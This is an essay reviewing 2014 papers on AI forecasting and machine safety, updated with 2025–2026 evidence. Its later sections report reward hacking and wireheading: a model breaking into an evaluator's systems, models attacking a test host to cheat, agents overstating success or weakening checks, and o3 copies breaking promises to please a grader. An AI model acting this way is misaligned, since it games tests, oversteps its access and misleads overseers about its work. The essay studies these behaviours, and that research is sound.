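AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, also cleaned up the dataset. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 people, but the gap makes sense, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it and probably also more likely to announce a date. Surveys gave dates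 roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts argues in *AI Timelines* that this kind of selection makes experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades.

One of the original findings that survived was that a forecaster's age had practically no correlation (−0.017) with the predicted wait for AI. This contradicts some people's suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

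So the paper had no good evidence that experts and non-experts predict similar dates. In the corrected figures, experts' dates differ by about 18 years depending on which kind of AI they work on, and the paper gives no way to tell which group's dates are better. The figures also don't show that experts are more accurate than non-experts.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* describes the five predictions in the case studies as poor, "especially the optimistic ones". The case-study paper is much more favourable to Dreyfus and Kurzweil, and treats the fifth case, Omohundro's drives, as a useful warning.

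The earliest case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well divided into parts. Its organisers had a record of turning complicated problems into working models, and computers were already doing calculations that had required skilled people. Nobody yet knew that understanding a sentence would be harder for a machine than advanced arithmetic. A sceptic might have pointed out that the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only about nine kilobytes of memory. The organisers' view was still the best available in 1955, but Armstrong and colleagues judge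 it very wrong, since in 2014 machines still could not do any of the four things properly.

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists and predicted that their early successes would be followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that human language is ambiguous, and that people work out its meaning through context and unconscious processes that the programs of the time lacked. The paper calls this "astoundingly prescient". But Dreyfus also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that intelligent machines would need something other than digital computers. The paper describes him as overconfident too, because by 2014 digital computers had beaten people at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

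Armstrong and colleagues argue that, by any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth group deserved more trust than Dreyfus, but "reality was completely opposite".

That verdict is now dated, because digital computers use language fluently and solve problems that no human had solved. Dreyfus was wrong, and the Dartmouth proposal right, about what machines could eventually do. But he was right about how hard it would be and partly right about the method. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody has written such a description for language, and the systems that work learned from enormous numbers of examples instead.

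The paper was arguably too hard on the Dartmouth organisers even in 2014. It tells readers to hold predictors to what they wrote, and the organisers wrote that a summer's work could bring "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, not solve them. A prediction this vague can look good or bad depending on the year it is judged, and Dreyfus's had the same weakness.

### Searle and Kurzweil

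John Searle's Chinese room seems an odd choice because it isn't a prediction. Searle imagines being locked in a room and following written instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position and understands nothing, so no performance by a machine, however good, could prove him wrong.

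Armstrong and colleagues find three predictions in the intuitions behind the argument. The first is that philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design AI. The second is that the approach that dominated AI in 1980, which relied on logic and on symbols with labels like "red" and "block", will fail. The third is that a team that builds a machine out of brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than an equally good team that programs an ordinary computer.

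They count the first two as correct and say it is too early to judge the third. They cite the field's move away from symbolic programs, which supports the second prediction but doesn't show that philosophy helped. The third now looks wrong, because today's leading systems borrow the idea of a network from the brain but are software on digital chips. Searle could accept this without giving up the original argument, which allowed for a machine that behaves exactly like a person. Extracting a prediction makes an argument testable, but the argument may still stand if the prediction fails.

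Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, made many predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the material for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. Each volunteer got the statements in a random order and worked down the list, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

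| Rating | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The paper reports this as 42% correct. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the 531 assessments, but averaging the results by volunteer changed them by only about a percentage point. A separate group of online volunteers, who did not use the random order, was harsher, rating 41% false.

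Armstrong and colleagues think 42% is a good score, because many of the statements were specific, such as one about people linking idle computers over the internet into a supercomputer as powerful as a brain. They admit that it's hard to tell in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. Without a score for another well-informed person writing in 1999, we can't tell how impressive 42% is.

Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 of these predictions correct in one review, and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues consider this gap the most telling result, because a forecaster who can't see his mistakes won't learn from them. They advise paying more attention to Kurzweil's model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, than to his judgement. They don't extend this advice to his broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", which also covers the evolution of life, a process that a meteor could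 have delayed by millions of years. When Armstrong ran a similar exercise in 2020 on the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half of them false. Kurzweil's method seems to have worked much better ten years ahead than twenty.

### Grind and insight

How predictable AI is depends partly on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and colleagues call a problem "grind" if enough work and money will reliably solve it, and say that managers can estimate grind fairly well, at least on projects they aren't involved in. Other problems need "insight", a new idea that no one can schedule. As an example, they ask how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, will be solved. If building AI is like that, any predicted date needs very wide error bars.

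On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), separately written tools also checked that the proof used the standard statement of the hypothesis.

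Forecasters were far off about when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05%.

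This is good evidence that nobody can date an insight, but it gives less support to the distinction between insight and grind. By Alpöge's account, both Alpöge and Claude contributed real ideas. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and where to apply them. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge with a suggestion, which Alpöge found astonishing, about the length of a chain of constructions. But the work took about six weeks from the earlier result that prompted it, and Williams notes that a month before the announcement, OpenAI had released 706 significant mathematical results at once. If companies can produce new ideas by running more models for longer, insight starts to depend on money and computing power, as grind does. That might eventually make insight easier to forecast, though so far it has mainly led forecasters to predict advances later than they happened.

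### Ted Goertzel's path

In *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, Ted Goertzel also makes a prediction that can be put through the same tests. Goertzel compares the history of AI in six areas: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. Most progress had come from narrow tools, but programmers now wanted software agents that could act by themselves in complex surroundings. Goertzel argues that this would require merging narrow AI with general AI, and that faster computers, more data and a better understanding of intelligence made the time right. Goertzel expects progress to depend increasingly on general AI for at least the next decade, and more likely for 25 years.

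"Depend increasingly" is hard to test. A more testable version is that the leading applied systems will be general ones by some date between 2024 and 2039. Seven years later, there was little sign of this. A 2021 Stanford review of the field, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, still described all state-of-the-art applications as narrow. Within a few more years the prediction was clearly coming true, as single models could write, program, do mathematics and act as agents.

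Goertzel therefore used six hand-picked histories to predict the direction correctly and the timing roughly, but the mechanism was somewhat different from what he predicted. Computing power and data mattered as much as he said, but a better understanding of the logic of intelligence mattered less, since the models learned most of what they do from data. General AI also replaced narrow tools more than it merged with them.

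### The year 2050

Müller takes the editorial's figure of 2050 from his survey with Bostrom, and in the same sentence refers readers to Armstrong and colleagues on whether to trust such estimates. By their standards, the survey's estimates deserve little trust, because the experts were judging a machine nobody had built and would get no feedback for decades. But Müller and Bostrom did ask for probabilities instead of a single date, and asking people directly should reduce the bias towards those who like to announce predictions.

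More recent surveys are more careful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In spring 2026 the panel considered an AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 2047.

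The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the date for even odds overall is later, around 2057 by interpolation. The match with Müller and Bostrom's 2050 is therefore partly a coincidence, and the two surveys also use different definitions of the machines in question. More notably, 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years away, within the 15 to 25 years that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s.

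Armstrong and colleagues would probably prefer a forecast from a model to one from a panel of experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has such a model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version predicted when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. It used measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. But someone still has to judge how long those tasks must be for AI to reach that point. The 2014 paper raises the same problem about Moore's law. The trend may be solid, but the forecast depends on an expert's opinion about which point on it amounts to AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that two of the group's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their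 dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

The new forecasts get feedback that the old ones lacked. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the length of task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November.

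For most of AI's history, the forecasts that failed predicted advances too early, but these predicted them too late. That is a reason to take the earlier part of the panel's range seriously, but not to replace 2050 with another confident date, because the misses are all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Williams raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding, and the panel's definition of AGI includes both kinds of work.

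## How did the other authors hope to make general AI safe or moral?

Whenever general AI arrives, someone will have to choose its goals and find a way to keep them intact as it becomes more capable. Omohundro relied on mathematical proof to keep a machine within limits. Four of the other papers are about the goals.

### Wireheading

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* uses "wireheading" for any way of triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Counterfeiters do this with money, and students who break into a school's computer do it with grades. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach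 it, ignored food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

A cleaning robot that gets a point for every minute its camera shows a clean floor, and that maximises only points, would do better to tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens than to clean. Africa and Ting (2025) prove a general version of this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that tampering always gives 1, and that honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is also less than 1. Tampering for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering from the start is therefore worth at least 1 − r more, whatever the value of γ.

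The proof assumes that tampering is always possible and always yields the full reward. In 2014 there were few real cases to compare it with, and both of Yampolskiy's come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by rewriting its own rules. One night it came to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it shut itself off, since a program that does nothing makes no errors. Another time, a rule appeared that did nothing but find highly rated rules and list itself as one of their sources, so it got credit for nearly everything good that happened in the system.

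A machine that only shut itself off would waste money, but Yampolskiy describes worse cases, in which the machine still needs the outside world. One machine turns all available matter into memory to store an ever larger score, and another kills the people who might interrupt its rewards. A third, rewarded for making people happy, alters them until they are happy with anything.

### Why each defence may fail

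Lenat's solution was to keep the code for Eurisko's reward where Eurisko couldn't edit it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for machines below human level but to backfire with a superintelligence, which would break the security or get a third party to break it.

Trouble came earlier than that. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It failed only because the institute had built those systems securely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

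Yampolskiy also goes through several other defences:

| Defence | How it would work | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting | The reward function returns to its original form soon after any edit | The machine can make one temporary edit after another |
| Revulsion | Designers make the machine averse to editing its reward | It has much the same weaknesses as hiding the reward |
| Indifference | Designers adjust the reward so that the machine gains nothing by changing its goals | Indirect actions and third parties can get round it |
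| Outside control | Laws, or other machines in a network, police the machine | Laws probably won't restrain it, though a network might |
| Competition | Machines that wirehead lose out to machines that don't | A single dominant superintelligence has no rivals |
| Learned goals | The machine works out which of many utility functions fits the evidence | It may learn to value the wrong thing |

By 2014 many researchers thought instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine would refuse to wirehead. Omohundro's example is a chess machine that keeps count of its wins in memory and could increase the count directly. If its utility function is about games won, and its model of the world represents winning correctly, it will predict that this change wins no games and reject it. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that values the number in memory, which will increase the number.

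Designers therefore need to tie goals to the world instead of to a measurement, and nobody knew how to do that for a machine that builds its own model of the world. If the machine revises that model, the things its goal refers to may no longer appear in it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but a machine can have an excellent model without anyone knowing which part of it to label "happiness".

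Yampolskiy's own objection is that a machine that predicts the effects of changing itself with 99% accuracy will still get one decision in a hundred wrong. A superintelligence makes trillions of decisions a second, so he argues that it will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. If errors are independent, the chance of making 100 such decisions without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 decisions it is below 1%.

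This argument proves less than Yampolskiy thinks. Few of those trillions of decisions would be about rewriting the machine's goals, and some of the mistakes would only block harmless changes. A cautious machine could also leave its goals alone whenever it was unsure. The argument does hold for a machine that rewrites itself often, since even a small error rate will eventually let a harmful change through.

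### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, and they tested it on two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A copy rewarded according to an outside measure of quality reached an accuracy of about 0.20. A third copy graded itself, but its grades did not affect its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the first, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The models did not need to understand what they were doing, because training strengthens whatever behaviour gets more reward.

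Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for something closer to a motive, which was whether a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded. They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, rewards. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in o3's training, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage of training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

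These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the public never used them. The 87% rate was close to the late version's rate before it received any documents, so the striking change was the fall to 9%. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that intelligence will protect a machine from wireheading. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes recognized that the goal conflicted with the measure of the goal, and still chose to satisfy the grader.

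The behaviour also occurs outside experiments. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which AI agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. The misconduct was severe in nearly 2% of sessions. In an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding test, 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often, because different benchmarks show opposite trends.

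### Goals taken too literally

A machine that never tampers with its reward can still follow its instructions literally in ways their writer didn't intend. Yampolskiy gives the example of the order "make all people happy". Killing everyone would satisfy it, since no unhappy people would remain. Forced lobotomies, surgery that fixes a smile on every face, or a daily cocktail of cocaine and Ecstasy might also satisfy it.

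Volunteers at the Open-Source Wish Project tried to write wishes that nobody could twist. Their wish for immortality specifies how fast the wisher heals, gives a phrase to say five times in order to die, and defines "year" by an ISO standard, yet the project's site still has a long list of corrections to it. Yampolskiy says careful wording helps only if whoever grants the wish is literal-minded, because a benevolent granter doesn't need it and a malicious one will search for the worst outcome the words allow. Longer and more formal wishes also contain more chances for error. Oddly, the paper still recommends a new unambiguous language as a possible step in the right direction.

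The paper's other suggestion, to give machines enough common sense to know what people mean, has held up better, since language models usually do know. But in a 2025 test by METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. It cheated in 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and still in 80% when they said "Please do not cheat", so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the cheating.

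### AIXI and its teachers

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises reward in a world it doesn't know. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI chooses its action at step k by the rule

y(k) = arg max over Y of { max over p of [ Σ 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q) ] }

Here y(k) is the chosen action and Y is any action the agent could take now. "Arg max" means the Y that makes the expression in braces largest. The letter p stands for a program that could control the agent. Given everything the agent has observed so far, p must output the agent's past actions and then Y. The letter q stands for a program that could be the world. Given the agent's actions, q must output exactly the observations and rewards the agent has received. The sum Σ covers every such q, and l(q) is the length of q in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024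 times as much as a 20-bit one. V(p, q) is the total reward p would collect in world q from step k to the last step the agent plans for.

Nobody can build AIXI because, as Heinisch explains in *Universal agents and utility functions*, it needs infinite computing power and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. AIXI is useful as a limiting case, and it is a wireheader because V counts only reward. If people hand out the rewards, AIXI will seize the channel that delivers them or force people to send high ones.

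Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, would use rewards only to start the agent's learning. Their agent divides its history into pieces and looks for a compact way of describing them. The descriptions serve as states of the world, such as "someone is hurt". While its teachers give rewards, the agent learns how good each state is. It then stores these values and tries to reach good states, partly or wholly ignoring new rewards. As its descriptions become more abstract, teachers can build on the values it already has, which Potapov and Rodionov compare to bringing up a child.

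They also build other agents, each with its own program and history, into the agent's picture of the world. Without other agents, the model reduces to AIXI. The "infant" agent finds the "mature" agents around it, works out what they want and adopts their values.

They tested the first idea in a small simulated world. The agent repeatedly moved through ten levels of five states, collecting small random rewards, and a teacher gave a reward of −100 for one dangerous move on the last level. Then the small rewards changed and the teacher stopped giving rewards. The figures show how often the agent still ended up in danger.

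| World | Teacher never stops | Teacher stops, ordinary learner | Teacher stops, stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Random | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

In the experiment, stored values worked as well as a permanent teacher, which shows that taught values can outlast the teaching. The experiment did not test whether those values carry over to new dangers, because the dangerous move stayed where it had been during the lessons. Nor did it test whether they prevent wireheading, because the agent had no way to tamper with its reward.

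In a second experiment, one agent had to discover what another valued without seeing its rewards. The first agent repeated an action in a given state for a while and counted how often that state came up again, assuming the other agent would return to states it valued. The other agent ended up with almost as much reward as when the first could see its values directly.

The scheme assumes that behaviour reveals what an agent wants. It also assumes that the mature agents' values are worth copying, and Potapov and Rodionov begin by supposing them perfect. They leave open how to combine the values of agents who disagree. A third assumption is that an infant AI is harmless, because it can't form a dangerous goal before it has a model of the world in which to express one. Its abilities and values can then grow together. Today's language models instead learn an enormous amount about the world from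 text before most of their training in how to behave.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already published methods for inferring wants from behaviour in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later became the standard method for chatbots, developers ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their judgements, and train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. This makes approval the target, which is what Potapov and Rodionov warned against. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. But Potapov and Rodionov's own agent could also learn to deceive in this way. It learns its values from rewards, so if fooling the teacher earned rewards during the lessons, the stored values will include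 fooling the teacher.

Hutter later worked on this problem. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and restricts the agent's actions to remove the incentive to corrupt that evidence. The restriction is defined by the agent's beliefs, so designers don't need to list forbidden actions. This method is more precise than the JETAI proposal, but it still needs rewards that are good evidence of what people value.

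### Stable goals and rational morals

Ben Goertzel assumes that the builders already have good goals and proposes a way to preserve them. His design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), surrounds another AI system. The inner program can improve, while the outer part keeps the original goals and tests possible replacements for the program against them. Müller writes in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that GOLEM "may be capable" of preserving its benevolent goals while it becomes more intelligent. The argument for this is informal, and the tests would have to predict the behavior of a program cleverer than its predecessor. GOLEM would also preserve badly chosen goals, so its builders would have to choose the right ones at the start.

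András Kornai tries to avoid having to choose an AGI's goals. Kornai argues that no physical safeguard can restrain an AGI, so any guarantee of safety must be logical, and looks for one in the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Acting for any purpose requires freedom and well-being, so agents must claim a right to both. Their only basis for this claim is that they are agents with purposes, which is also true of other agents, so they contradict themselves if they deny others the same right. If this argument holds, an AGI at least as rational and autonomous as a person would have to respect human rights, whatever its other goals.

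Kornai makes the conclusion conditional on a formal proof that Gewirth's argument is sound. Many philosophers reject his step from needing freedom to having a right to it. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, needs electricity but can take it without claiming a right to it. Even a perfect proof would show only that an immoral machine was inconsistent, and this would protect people only if the machine acted on its own reasoning.

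Kornai still defends the approach. In slides from April 2025, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai, 2025), he suggests that it would not be hard to turn language models into agents that set their own goals. Such an agent would have to declare itself one, and by doing so would submit to Gewirth's principle. However, a language model can easily declare something without abiding by it. The o3 copies, for example, broke explicit promises.

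### Brundage's doubts

In "Limitations and risks of machine ethics", Miles Brundage argues that building morality into machines may make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it. His reasons are that people disagree about ethics, duties conflict, machines have limited computing power, and the world is too complicated for machines to foresee the effects of what they do.

Most of the issue's proposals run into at least one of these limits. Potapov and Rodionov's proposal needs teachers with perfect values, AIXI needs computing power that no machine will have, and GOLEM must predict what its improved versions will do. Kornai's reply is the boldest. A proof that every rational agent must respect rights would settle part of the disagreement about ethics, but the proof is missing. Recent evidence also supports Brundage. Rogero reports that when Anthropic studied models that had learned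 to cheat in training, reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the resulting bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Still, the lack of a guarantee is a weak criticism, because no other safety method offers one outside a mathematical model. It would be more useful to know how much each method reduces the danger, which Brundage's general argument doesn't show. He also argues that even technically perfect machine ethics would not ensure a good outcome for society, because people decide which machines get built, whose values they have and what they are for. This objection is harder to answer, and none of the four proposals deals with it.

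### What people might owe a simulated brain

The papers discussed so far treat the machine as something to control. In "Ethics of brain emulations", Anders Sandberg considers a different route to general AI, in which researchers scan a brain in fine detail and run the result as software. They would presumably start with laboratory animals, which raises the questions of whether a simulated mouse could suffer and whether it would have rights.

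Nobody can settle this by looking at the code, so Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then need the same justification if done on an emulated mouse. The rule is cautious and easy to apply to an accurate emulation, but it gives less guidance on the first emulations, which would probably be faulty and might suffer in ways that no healthy animal does.

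Yampolskiy, by contrast, knows of no way to make a computer feel pain and sees no reason to think a machine would mind losing points as a punishment. That is reasonable for an ordinary AI program whose reward is a number in memory. But a working copy of a mouse's brain would include the circuits that make a mouse cry out and pull away, so switching on its punishment signal a million times to train it might be torture.
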